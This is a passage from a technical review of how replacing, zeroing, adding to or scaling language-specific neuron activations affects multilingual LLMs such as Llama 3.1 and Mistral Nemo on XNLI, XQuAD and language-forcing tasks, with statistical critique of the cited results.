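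The gap remained when they replaced much more of the model at once. They looked for small circuits, which are sets of connections between components that can perform a task while constants replace everything else. When they kept 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, the best circuit they found had a loss 62% lower with optimal constants than with means, and 88% lower than with values from other prompts.

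The gap may be smaller for single neurons, because a neuron edited in the usual way has only one number to adjust. Li and Janson had many to adjust in their search, since an attention head or feed-forward block outputs a whole vector, and their comparison of single components also allowed different constants at different positions in the sentence. They also point out that a component that normally carries strong, exact information may have no suitable constant, because every possible value implies something definite about the input.

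Optimal ablation also can't improve a model by its own measure, which is how closely the edited model matches the original, so the best possible result is no change. To find a constant that improves Hindi answers, a researcher would have to compare the edited model's answers with correct ones instead. That requires labelled examples, and a value tuned on English examples might not suit Hindi.

### Is zero a neutral value?

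Researchers who study circuits often avoid replacing activations with zero. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call zero arbitrary and warn that it can take a model far off-distribution, meaning that its internal values no longer resemble those on ordinary inputs. They consider it more principled to use the mean activation over a reference set of inputs or the activation from another input (resampling).

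The advantage of mean replacement, in their account, is that it deletes only the information that varies within the reference set. If the reference set is Hindi text, a neuron's mean preserves its usual contribution to marking text as Hindi but deletes the differences between Hindi sentences. If the reference set covers many languages, the mean also deletes the differences between languages.

This explains why replacing activations with their mean over Hindi text seems like a good way to strengthen Hindi, but could still hurt performance on XNLI, where the label depends on differences between Hindi sentences.

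Replacing a neuron's value with its mean can also push the model off-distribution. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any replacement, including the mean, creates a combination of values that the model would never produce on its own. In their view, this matters only if later layers respond differently to the new value than they would to the original.

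Evidence from image networks favours zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, trained networks to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, then replaced more and more of the networks' feature maps. Each feature map is a grid of activations that responds to one visual pattern. Setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, so the researchers used zero in all their other experiments.

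The activation function may explain this result, though Morcos and colleagues didn't test why it occurred. Their networks used ReLU, which turns every negative input into zero. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on 90% of images and 1 on the other 10%, so its mean is 0.1. The average squared change is similar for both replacements, at 0.09 for the mean and 0.10 for zero. But replacing the output with zero leaves it unchanged on 90% of images, while replacing it with the mean changes it on every image, to a value the unit never normally outputs. When hundreds of units are replaced with their means, these small nonzero values could add up.

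SiLU doesn't produce this pile-up of exact zeros, so the result may not carry over to models like Llama 3.1. Training can also make zero neutral. Li and Janson point out that a network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, learns to treat zero as a sign that information is missing.

### Common values and values from other inputs

If zero works well in ReLU networks because it is the most common value, the most common value might also work well elsewhere. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama tested this idea, which they call peak ablation, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024). They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and replace the neuron's activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin.

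The peak of a neuron's activation distribution can be far from its mean. Suppose the activation is close to −1 on slightly more than half of inputs and close to 1 on the rest. The mean is near 0, a value that hardly ever occurs. The peak is near −1, which later layers can use, but it's off by about 2 on almost half of the inputs. Replacing the activation with the peak therefore causes about twice the average squared change that replacing it with the mean does.

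Resampling also writes in values that the neuron really produces. If a' is the activation on an independent input from the same distribution, the average squared change is

E[(a − a')²] = 2Var(a)

Replacing an activation with a value resampled from another input produces, on average, twice the squared change that replacing it with the mean does. If the activation is normally distributed, this is still less than the change from using the 90th percentile. A resampled value also carries specific information about the wrong input, so it's likely to cause spoofing.

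Pochinkov and colleagues compared these methods on attention neurons, the individual numbers that an attention head computes before its final projection. They replaced a growing share of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows how often two of their models predicted the correct token. Mistral 7B predicts the next token, and RoBERTa fills in hidden words. The replacement values in the last row came from random sequences of tokens.

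| Replacement | Mistral, 50% replaced | Mistral, 90% replaced | RoBERTa, 50% replaced | RoBERTa, 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 51.3% | 11.7% | 52.6% | 6.4% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 10.8% | 51.1% | 10.5% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 9.5% | 48.7% | 11.2% |
| Resampled | 26.1% | 7.4% | 24.8% | 7.6% |

Without replacement, Mistral scored 60.1% and RoBERTa 73.0%. In Mistral, the peak did best with either half or 90% of the neurons replaced, but it beat the mean by only a point or two. In RoBERTa, the peak was slightly ahead at half and clearly behind zero and the mean at 90%. In an image model, the three replacements were too close to separate.

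We'd expect the differences to be small, because most of these neurons have roughly symmetrical activations centred on zero, so the peak, the mean and zero are nearly equal. Pochinkov and colleagues chose attention neurons partly for this reason. Neurons in a feed-forward block are harder to analyse because their activation function favours positive values. The published Llama statistics, with a mean well below zero, suggest that the choice of replacement value matters more there.

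Resampling from random tokens did much worse in most cases, but this is a severe test because models rarely see such text. When Li and Janson resampled from other prompts for the same task, it did slightly less harm than zero replacement.

### Do conclusions change with the replacement value?

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier circuit analyses and found that no two used the same replacement method. Small changes in the method could greatly change a circuit's score, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model. They argue that the score therefore reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

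Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found more agreement on a different question, about how much removing the circuit itself lowers accuracy. They tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each task, they used two methods to estimate which feed-forward neurons mattered most, and selected those that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They then set these neurons to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

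They then repeated the experiment with mean replacements. They computed a separate mean for each position in the prompt, using altered versions of the task's own prompts that kept the format but changed the correct answer. These means preserve much information about the format, which a single mean over Wikipedia text wouldn't.

The drops in accuracy from zero replacement and mean replacement correlated at 0.86 for one selection method and 0.80 for the other. With stricter selections of neurons, the correlations rose to between 0.91 and 0.98. Both replacements also supported the main conclusion that removing a task's own neurons hurt it more than removing another task's neurons. The difference was 29.4 percentage points with zero and 36.1 with the mean for one selection method, and 26.8 and 30.7 for the other.

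Individual results varied more with the choice of replacement. Li and Subramani also measured how much more accuracy fell when they removed a task's neurons than when they removed random ones, as a share of the model's original accuracy. For one selection method in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, this figure was 0.49 with zero replacement and 0.36 with mean replacement. The choice between zero and the mean could therefore noticeably change how much neurons appeared to matter, although it seldom changed which ones appeared to.

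Zero and mean replacement agreed here, where the mean came from closely matched prompts. A mean from different data can do far more damage than zero, as it did for the English neurons in the distribution-aware experiments.

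## What happened when replacement was tried on cross-lingual tasks?

In work presented in May 2025 at a workshop for negative results, Mondal and colleagues overwrote the activations of neurons associated with a language. The model usually got worse at tasks in that language. The few gains were mostly small enough to be chance, but many of the losses were far too large to explain that way, and some left the model scoring close to random guessing.

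### The set-up

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on English task data using LoRA, which trains a small addition to a weight matrix and leaves the matrix itself frozen. In the main experiment, they applied LoRA only to the attention layers, so the neurons they later edited kept their original weights. They derived the replacement constants from Wikipedia text in each test language. They chose languages with relatively low published scores on each task: Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu for XNLI, and Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese for XQuAD.

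Every experiment was run on two sets of neurons, which barely overlap. One set was selected with LAPE and the other with the paper's own 90th-percentile score, whose formula is ambiguous. The 90th percentile is also one of the replacement values, so "threshold neurons" is a clearer name for the second set.

The edits probably changed very few neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B with the same seven languages that Mondal and colleagues used for Vietnamese and Chinese. It found 442 Vietnamese neurons and 715 Chinese ones, each less than 0.2% of the model's neurons.

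### The scores

These are the XNLI accuracies. For a typical neuron, the inserted value rises from left to right.

| Model, neurons | Language | No edit | 5th | 10th | 25th | Mean | 75th | Zero | 90th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LAPE | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 73.6 | 77.7 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| | Hindi | 75.0 | 74.8 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
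| | Urdu | 70.0 | 68.6 | 68.7 | 69.7 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama, threshold | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 79.3 | 79.5 |
| | Hindi | 75.0 | 75.0 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 71.2 |
| | Urdu | 70.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| Mistral, LAPE | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 80.6 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 80.5 |
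| | Hindi | 76.1 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 71.0 | 69.8 | 67.8 | 74.9 | 66.9 | 66.6 |
| | Urdu | 66.8 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| Mistral, threshold | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 37.4 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 67.4 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| | Hindi | 76.1 | 62.4 | 66.3 | 69.3 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| | Urdu | 66.8 | 54.6 | 61.6 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 61.3 | 59.7 |

The XQuAD scores below are exact match, which the paper rounds to whole numbers.

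| Model, neurons | Language | No edit | 5th | 10th | 25th | Mean | 75th | Zero | 90th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LAPE | Vietnamese | 41 | 4 | 10 | 39 | 40 | 36 | 32 | 31 | 28 |
| | Hindi | 38 | 38 | 37 | 39 | 40 | 38 | 23 | 36 | 36 |
| | Chinese | 56 | 20 | 33 | 22 | 10 | 3 | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama, threshold | Vietnamese | 41 | 33 | 36 | 39 | 39 | 26 | 42 | 23 | 24 |
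| | Hindi | 38 | 23 | 31 | 35 | 34 | 35 | 38 | 36 | 32 |
| | Chinese | 56 | 40 | 50 | 56 | 61 | 59 | 55 | 56 | 56 |
| Mistral, LAPE | Vietnamese | 39 | 10 | 11 | 37 | 42 | 40 | 13 | 40 | 39 |
| | Hindi | 38 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 38 | 22 | 37 | 34 |
| | Chinese | 47 | 1 | 24 | 35 | 24 | 4 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, threshold | Vietnamese | 39 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 26 | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| | Hindi | 38 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 26 | 34 | 33 | 37 | 37 |
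| | Chinese | 47 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 46 | 26 | 48 | 20 | 15 |

The paper's main tables cover four of these edits (the mean, zero, and the 10th and 90th percentiles), giving 48 edited scores per task. On XNLI, seven of the 48 were better than the unedited model's scores, 40 were worse and one was equal. The largest gain was 0.6 points, for Vietnamese in Mistral. On XQuAD, six exact-match scores were better, 39 were worse and three were equal. The largest gain was 5 points, for Chinese in Llama.

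The edits did slightly better on F1, which rose in 11 of the 48 cases, by at most 3.2 points. Results for the other four percentiles, which appear only in the appendix, include four more gains on XNLI and three more in exact match on XQuAD, none larger than those in the main tables.

The losses were much bigger. Setting Mistral's Vietnamese threshold neurons to their 10th percentile cut XNLI accuracy from 80.5% to 40.7%, where guessing scores 33%. The same edit reduced XQuAD exact match to 0 in all three languages, with F1 scores between 6.5 and 17.0. Setting LAPE's neurons to the 90th percentile, a value meant to strengthen Chinese, also reduced Mistral's exact match in Chinese to 0.

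### Could the gains be noise?

The best XNLI gain, 0.6 points, amounts to about 30 more correct answers out of 5,000. Both versions of the model answered the same questions, so the uncertainty depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, out of n, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about

√(b + c) / n

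Mondal and colleagues don't report how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports both counts for a similar edit. Setting LAPE's neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to their mean over other languages changed 392 of 6,300 Belebele answers in the target languages from right to wrong and 219 from wrong to right, a total of 9.7%. If the same share changed on XNLI, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be about 0.44 points, and a gain of 0.6 points would be 1.4 standard errors. In 48 attempts with no real effect, chance would produce about four gains at least that large.

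The true standard error is probably a little larger, because XNLI's pairs come in threes that share a premise and so aren't independent. Mondal and colleagues say only that they used all of the "evaluation data". If this means the 2,500 development pairs and not the 5,000 test pairs, the standard error would be about 0.6.

The gain in Chinese exact match in Llama is harder to dismiss as noise. The score rose from 56 to 61, which is about 60 more exact answers out of 1,190. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the gain is about 2.5 standard errors. It would probably be more in a paired comparison, because both scores come from the same questions. F1 also rose, from 77.5 to 80.7. In Mistral, the same edit barely changed exact match, which went from 47 to 46, but raised F1 from 74.9 to 77.4.

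There may be a small real effect, but it doesn't seem to come from strengthening Chinese. In Llama, six of the eight constants raised F1, including zero and the 25th percentile. Since both high and low constants helped, the benefit might come from removing these neurons' variation, or from disturbing the network in a way that happens to suit this test. The other exact-match gains, of 1 to 3 points, could easily be due to chance.

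Noise can't explain the losses. On XNLI, 13 of the 48 scores fell by more than 2 points, which is too large a drop to be sampling error even if we treat the scores before and after as independent. On XQuAD, 27 of the 48 scores fell by at least 5 points.

### Higher values did not reliably help

Setting LAPE's Hindi neurons in Mistral to higher constants steadily lowered accuracy on Hindi XNLI, from 73.0% at the 5th percentile to 66.6% at the 95th. The unedited model scored 76.1%. If active Hindi neurons helped the model with Hindi, higher constants should have raised accuracy.

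When constants replaced the activations of Mistral's Vietnamese threshold neurons, XNLI accuracy rose from 37.4% with the 5th-percentile constant to 81.1% with the 95th. The unedited model scored 80.5%, so the high constants mostly avoided the damage that the low ones did. They also cut Vietnamese exact match on XQuAD from 39 to 29 at the 90th percentile and to 15 at the 95th.

A researcher who picked the 95th percentile for Vietnamese because it did well on XNLI would lose more than half of the exact answers on XQuAD. To choose a constant safely, they would need labelled Vietnamese examples for each task, which zero-shot transfer is supposed to make unnecessary.

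### Is zero harmless?

Mondal and colleagues argue that setting a neuron's activation to zero doesn't truly deactivate it. Their argument depends on zeroing doing little harm to task scores, but the results look different when averaged separately for the two sets of neurons. The table shows the average change in score, in points, across both models and three languages.

| Task and neurons | Mean | Zero | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
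|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, LAPE | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| XNLI, threshold | −3.6 | −1.0 | −9.8 | −1.9 |
| XQuAD exact match, LAPE | −11.3 | −20.3 | −18.0 | −18.7 |
| XQuAD exact match, threshold | −7.0 | −0.7 | −23.7 | −9.7 |

Replacing activations with zero did little harm on XNLI, or on XQuAD with the threshold neurons. But on XQuAD with LAPE's neurons, which earlier researchers had zeroed to study language, it was the worst of the four edits. It cut exact match from 38 to 23 in Hindi for Llama and from 47 to 14 in Chinese for Mistral. F1 also fell most with zero, by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the 10th percentile.

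The Hindi results for LAPE's neurons are especially odd. In both models, replacing activations with any percentile value from the 5th to the 95th left exact match between 34 and 40, but replacing them with zero reduced it to 22 or 23, even though zero lies between those percentiles for a typical neuron.

A likely explanation is that LAPE's neurons fire unusually often. If most of the Hindi neurons have positive activations on nearly all Hindi text, even their 5th-percentile activations are above zero, so setting them to zero would be the strongest deactivation that Mondal and colleagues tried on them.

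One pair of results may also contain a copying error. For Chinese in Llama with LAPE's neurons, zero and the 10th percentile have identical exact-match (33) and F1 (63.2) scores, while the neighbouring 5th and 25th percentiles have exact-match scores of only 20 and 22.

### Right place, wrong boundaries

Setting Llama's Chinese LAPE neurons to their mean activation reduced exact match from 56 to 10, but F1 only from 77.5 to 62.8. This gap suggests that a lost ability to find answers does not fully explain the drop, since that should have lowered both scores by similar amounts.

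We can separate the two kinds of failure with a little arithmetic. An exact answer has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 of the inexact answers, with all scores written as fractions, is

(F1 − exact match) / (1 − exact match)

The last column of this table gives the result as a percentage, for edits to LAPE's neurons.

| Model, language | Edit | Exact match | F1 | F1 of inexact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
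| Llama, Chinese | None | 56 | 77.5 | 49 |
| | Mean | 10 | 62.8 | 59 |
| | 90th percentile | 3 | 56.1 | 55 |
| | Zero | 33 | 63.2 | 45 |
| Mistral, Chinese | None | 47 | 74.9 | 53 |
| | Mean | 24 | 74.0 | 66 |
| | 90th percentile | 0 | 61.6 | 62 |
| | Zero | 14 | 53.3 | 46 |
| Llama, Hindi | None | 38 | 64.1 | 42 |
| | Zero | 23 | 49.9 | 35 |

Under the mean and 90th-percentile edits, the inexact answers in Chinese overlapped more with the references than before, as we'd expect if many exact answers had become near misses. If the answers that were already inexact in Llama stayed the same, the ones that stopped being exact under the mean edit had an average F1 of about 68. For comparison, an answer that contains the whole reference but is twice as long as it has an F1 of 67.

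The pattern is even clearer for the mean edit in Mistral, where exact match halved from 47 to 24 but F1 fell by less than a point. On the same assumption, the answers that stopped being exact had an average F1 of about 96, the score a 12-character answer gets when it has one extra character.

These edits seem to have left the model able to find the right part of the paragraph but worse at starting or ending its answer in the right place. The extra character could be punctuation. The usual SQuAD scoring script strips only English punctuation, so an otherwise perfect answer followed by a Chinese full stop would not count as an exact match. Reading a few dozen answers would show whether this happened. If it did, trimming the punctuation from the output would recover much of the lost exact-match score.

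Replacing activations with zero seems to have done a different kind of damage. The model chose the wrong text more often, since the F1 of its inexact answers fell in all three cases in the table. Replacing them with the 10th percentile lowered this score even more in Vietnamese. In Llama, exact match fell from 41 to 10 and overall F1 from 73.5 to 43.2, so the F1 of inexact answers fell from 55 to 37.

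### Why perplexity and task accuracy disagree

Mondal and colleagues also measured perplexity after setting each language's neurons to zero. They report that perplexity rose significantly without a matching drop in task performance. This fairly describes XNLI, but the LAPE results show that it doesn't describe XQuAD.

In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, zeroing the neurons that LAPE identified as Vietnamese in Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning multiplied perplexity on Vietnamese text by 1.5. The corresponding edit to Mondal and colleagues' fine-tuned version of the model lowered its score on Vietnamese XNLI by only 0.7 points, but lowered exact match on XQuAD by 9 points.

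That paper's task results again differ between multiple choice (Belebele) and written solutions (MGSM). The next table shows the results of setting the neurons LAPE identified for each language to their mean activation over the other languages.

| Language | Perplexity multiplied by | Points lost on Belebele | Points lost on MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 8.7 | 6.2 | 23.6 |
| Vietnamese | 2.5 | 4.6 | not tested |
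| Indonesian | 1.4 | 2.7 | not tested |
| Chinese | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| French | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Spanish | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| English | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Perplexity is a reasonable guide here to which edits do the most harm, but it poorly predicts how many points a task will lose. The Japanese edit made the model much worse at predicting Japanese text, yet lowered its score on multiple-choice reading by only about 6 points.

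The scoring method explains part of this. On Belebele, the experimenters added up the log-probabilities the model gave to each option's tokens and took the option with the highest total as its answer. An edit therefore changes the answer only if it affects the options unequally. If the four totals are −10, −12, −13 and −15, and an edit makes Japanese words less likely and lowers every total by 5, perplexity rises sharply but the first option still has the highest total.

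A written solution has no such protection, because the model continues from its own text, including any mistakes. If an edit gave each token a 1% chance of going badly wrong, only 37% of 100-token solutions would avoid such a mistake.

XNLI is even less exposed to damage in text generation, because Mondal and colleagues trained a classification head, a small final layer that turns the model's internal state into one of three labels, so the model never has to write Vietnamese. LAPE's neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are mostly in the late layers, where damage could disrupt word choice, and so raise perplexity, without necessarily affecting the information the classifier uses.

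Perplexity can rise a lot while XNLI accuracy hardly changes, so an edit that lowered perplexity on Hindi text might also barely improve accuracy on Hindi XNLI.

### The missing comparison with random neurons

Mondal and colleagues didn't apply their test-time edits to randomly chosen neurons for comparison, so a loss of a point or two is hard to interpret. Zeroing Vietnamese neurons might hurt performance because they process Vietnamese, or because zeroing a few hundred neurons of any kind does some harm.

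Le and Li (2026) ran this comparison in *CRANE* with zero replacement on Llama 2 7B, using multiple-choice tests without fine-tuning. MMLU has exam questions in English, and C-Eval has them in Chinese. Each row below shows accuracy before and after they zeroed neurons for the language of the test.

| Test | No edit | LAPE neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
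| C-Eval (Chinese) | 34.7 | 34.1 | 31.7 |
| Belebele (Vietnamese) | 37.2 | 38.3 | 36.0 |

Zeroing random neurons did more harm than zeroing the neurons LAPE selected in all three languages. The Vietnamese differences are small for a test of 900 questions, but the English and Chinese ones are harder to attribute to chance. Random neurons possibly did more harm because they are more likely to be in the middle layers, where the model may do more of the processing these tests require.

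If the same is true of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, the average loss of about 1 point from zeroing neurons on XNLI may have little to do with language. Zeroing random neurons seems unlikely to cause the large losses on XQuAD, such as a fall in exact match from 56 to 10, but only a direct test could rule this out.

Le and Li also selected neurons by their estimated contribution to the model's output instead of by how often they fired. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons selected this way cut Vietnamese Belebele accuracy from 37.2% to 22.3%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. It also cut English MMLU accuracy from 45.8% to 35.2%, so these neurons weren't specific to Vietnamese. The neurons that mark a language seem to be largely different from those the model needs for a task in that language.

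Other features of Mondal and colleagues' set-up limit how far their results generalise. They tested only two models, similar in size, and loaded both in 4-bit precision, which stores each weight as one of 16 levels. This compression introduces small errors throughout the network, and it's unclear whether it makes a model more sensitive to edits. Their constants came from encyclopedia articles, but XNLI includes telephone conversations and fiction, and an XQuAD input combines a paragraph with a question.

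Later results are mixed. Xie, Kim and colleagues edited language neurons in instruction-tuned models (*Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*) and found that performance improved by only 0.1% on average, with effects that varied between models and tasks. *Language Arithmetics* and *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) report gains, the second by blending activations instead of overwriting them.

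### Training the neurons instead

If overwriting a neuron destroys information, training it might work better, because a trained neuron still responds to the input. Mondal and colleagues tested this on XNLI by restricting LoRA to language neurons.

Ordinary LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where only the thin matrices B and A are trained. Mondal and colleagues used a rank of 64, so B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows. For one of Llama's feed-forward matrices, with 4,096 × 14,336 entries, B and A together have about 1.2 million entries, compared with 58.7 million in W.

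The restricted version multiplies the update, entry by entry, by a mask M of ones and zeros:

W + M ⊗ (BA)

The mask is 1 for weights that belong to a language neuron and 0 everywhere else, so the update changes only those neurons. Mondal and colleagues also kept training the attention layers and the classification head. They trained the English neurons, the target language's neurons, and both together, always on English XNLI examples. As a control, they trained ten randomly chosen neurons per layer.

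This table shows the accuracies for Llama 3.1 without any test-time edit. The language neurons are LAPE's.

| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Target language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
| Random | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

Training the Vietnamese neurons was no better than training random ones, and neither improved on training the attention layers alone. Mondal and colleagues conclude that LoRA on the attention layers is enough to learn the task.

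The training may also have been too weak to test the idea properly. A LAPE neuron for Hindi fires on few English tokens, so its gate value on English text is usually close to zero. It then contributes little to the model's answer, and its weights receive little training signal. Two passes through English examples, at a learning rate of one millionth, might hardly have changed those weights. A fairer test would train these neurons on ordinary Hindi text, which needs no task labels, and then measure XNLI accuracy.

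Adding test-time edits to the newly trained Llama models didn't help much either. Of 72 scores with edits, 12 were higher than the same model's score without them. All 12 were in Urdu, and the largest gain was 0.7 points.

One Urdu result shows that such gains mean little. Zeroing LAPE's Urdu neurons lowered accuracy by 1.5 points in the original fine-tuned model but raised it by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the three models with trained language neurons. These models had nearly identical accuracy before the edit, so even the direction of a small effect can depend on the training run.

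## Does adding or scaling work better than overwriting?

Adding to a neuron's activation or scaling it lets the activation keep varying with the input, whereas overwriting does not. For this reason, two papers responding to Mondal and colleagues used these edits instead, one adding to the activations of language neurons and the other scaling them. Both reported better task scores. Addition works better than overwriting for changing the language of a reply, at least in Llama 3.1. It's less clear that adding or scaling improves task performance, because the unedited models in these experiments often failed for reasons unrelated to how well they understood the language.

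### Adding a neuron's mean

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov and colleagues select neurons with LAPE and change each activation a at every token:

a becomes a + b

Here b is the neuron's average activation on text in the language they want to strengthen. They say this is less destructive than overwriting. To switch a language off, they multiply its neurons' activations by zero.

Addition can still move an activation further than overwriting. The neuron in the earlier example averages 0.6 on two Hindi sentences, so adding 0.6 doubles its average to 1.2. The average squared change is 0.36, compared with 0.16 for overwriting with the mean. In general, the average squared change is b² for adding the mean b and Var(a) for overwriting the activation a with it. Addition therefore moves a neuron further on text in its own language whenever its mean is larger than its standard deviation.

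On an English prompt, the same neuron is nearly inactive, and both edits bring it to about 0.6. Once the model starts to reply in Hindi, the neuron becomes active on its own, so addition takes it to about 1.2 while overwriting holds it at 0.6. Any advantage of addition in switching languages may therefore come partly from the higher activation. Also testing overwriting at 1.2 would help separate the effect of the activation level from that of the editing method.

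### Switching the language of a reply

Gurgurov and colleagues compared the edits on a task they call language forcing. They asked a model six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages and used the edits to make it answer in a different language from the question. An automatic classifier identified the language of each answer. The table gives the percentage success rates from the latest version of the paper for the largest selection of neurons (the 5% with the lowest LAPE).

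| Model | Edit to the target language's neurons | That edit alone | With the source language's neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Add the mean | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| | Overwrite with the mean | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| | Add a difference of means | 37.5 | 51.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | Add the mean | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| | Overwrite with the mean | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| | Add a difference of means | 8.1 | 9.0 |

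The difference of means is the neuron's average in the target language minus its average in the other 20.

In Llama, addition worked best at every selection size. With the source neurons turned off, its lead over overwriting grew from 6.6 points at 1% of neurons to 12.6 at 5%. Overwriting stopped improving at about 3%, as we'd expect if overwriting each additional neuron also removed something useful.

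None of the edits worked well in Mistral Nemo. The percentages in the table are consistent with a total of 2,646 answers (6 × 21 × 21), which would include the pairs where the question is already in the target language. These pairs could contribute almost 5 percentage points, so the edits switched very few answers. Overwriting did slightly better than addition at all five selection sizes when the source neurons were off.

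In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) compared the two operations using the same value for both. They gave three small models factual sentences with the answer missing and checked whether an edit raised the probability of the answer in the target language relative to the answer in the sentence's language. An edit can raise this relative probability without changing what the model writes.

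Overwriting worked better than adding by 1 to 3 percentage points when both used the same value, each neuron's highest activation in the sentence. In steering from Indonesian into 14 other languages, overwriting all of a neuron's activations with this value succeeded 69.7%, 84.9% and 68.9% of the time in the three models, compared with 67.6%, 83.5% and 65.8% for adding it to them. The source of the value made a larger difference. Overwriting with a high value taken from text in the target language raised success to between 96% and 99%, a gain of 11 to 30 points.

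The classifier in *Language Arithmetics* checks only whether a reply is in the target language, not whether it answers the question. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark from Gurgurov's group, also measures relevance. It has 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, and another language model grades each answer as irrelevant, partly relevant or clearly relevant. The final score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and the average relevance. If every answer were in the target language but the average relevance were 0.5, the score would be 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 67%.

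In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the best edit to LAPE neurons scored 80.1% on average, and a steering vector in the residual stream scored 84.5%. Simply asking for the language in the prompt scored about 67%. However, the averages hide a reversal for languages that the model knows less well:

| Target language | Neuron edit | Steering vector | Request in English |
|---|---|---|---|
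| Hindi | 93.2 | 90.5 | 52.5 |
| French | 96.5 | 96.4 | 66.8 |
| Swahili | 52.7 | 49.8 | 83.8 |
| Georgian | 27.4 | 32.9 | 80.3 |
| Maltese | 20.8 | 15.6 | 68.7 |

For Swahili, Georgian and Maltese, which have far less text online than French, the written request worked much better than either edit.

### Task scores after addition

Gurgurov and colleagues also tested addition on translation, XQuAD, XNLI and Belebele, using the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo without fine-tuning them. For each test language, they tried activating the neurons of many languages.

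Most combinations of languages had no effect or gave improvements described as modest, up to 10–20%. Activating the neurons of the test language or a related one, such as another Romance language for Spanish, usually helped. Translation and question answering benefited most consistently. Results on XNLI and Belebele were mixed, and activating the neurons of a distant language sometimes lowered the score.

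They give three reasons why their results differ from those of Mondal and colleagues: they tested more languages, addition preserves more of the original activations, and they did no fine-tuning. Only the second reason is about the edit, and they didn't test it on these tasks. They compared addition with overwriting only for language forcing. Testing more languages doesn't explain much of the difference either, since Mondal and colleagues found no reliable benefit in Hindi, which both papers tested.

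That leaves fine-tuning. These are the accuracies of the unedited models on XNLI, where guessing gets 33%:

| Model | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, prompted (*Language Arithmetics*) | 33.4 | 33.1 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted (*Language Arithmetics*) | 35.8 | 28.9 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned in English (Mondal and colleagues) | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |

With this prompt, Mistral Nemo did about as well as guessing among the three labels (33.3%), even in English (33.8%). Llama did little better in English (42.9%) and far worse than guessing in Urdu (13.0%), probably because many of its Urdu answers weren't one of the three labels. If its valid answers were no better than guesses, only about 39% of its answers were valid, because 0.39 × 33.3% is 13%. An edit that turned every answer into a random valid label would raise accuracy by 20 points without improving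 the model's grasp of Urdu.

The pattern of gains fits this explanation. Hindi and Urdu, the two languages below chance, gained disproportionately from activating the neurons of almost any language. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that polysemantic neurons, which take part in representing several unrelated things, may be responsible. But Urdu wasn't among the 21 languages for which they identified neurons, so all of its gains came from other languages' neurons. It would be much less surprising for so many languages' neurons to disrupt a tendency to answer in the wrong format than for them all to improve inference in Urdu.

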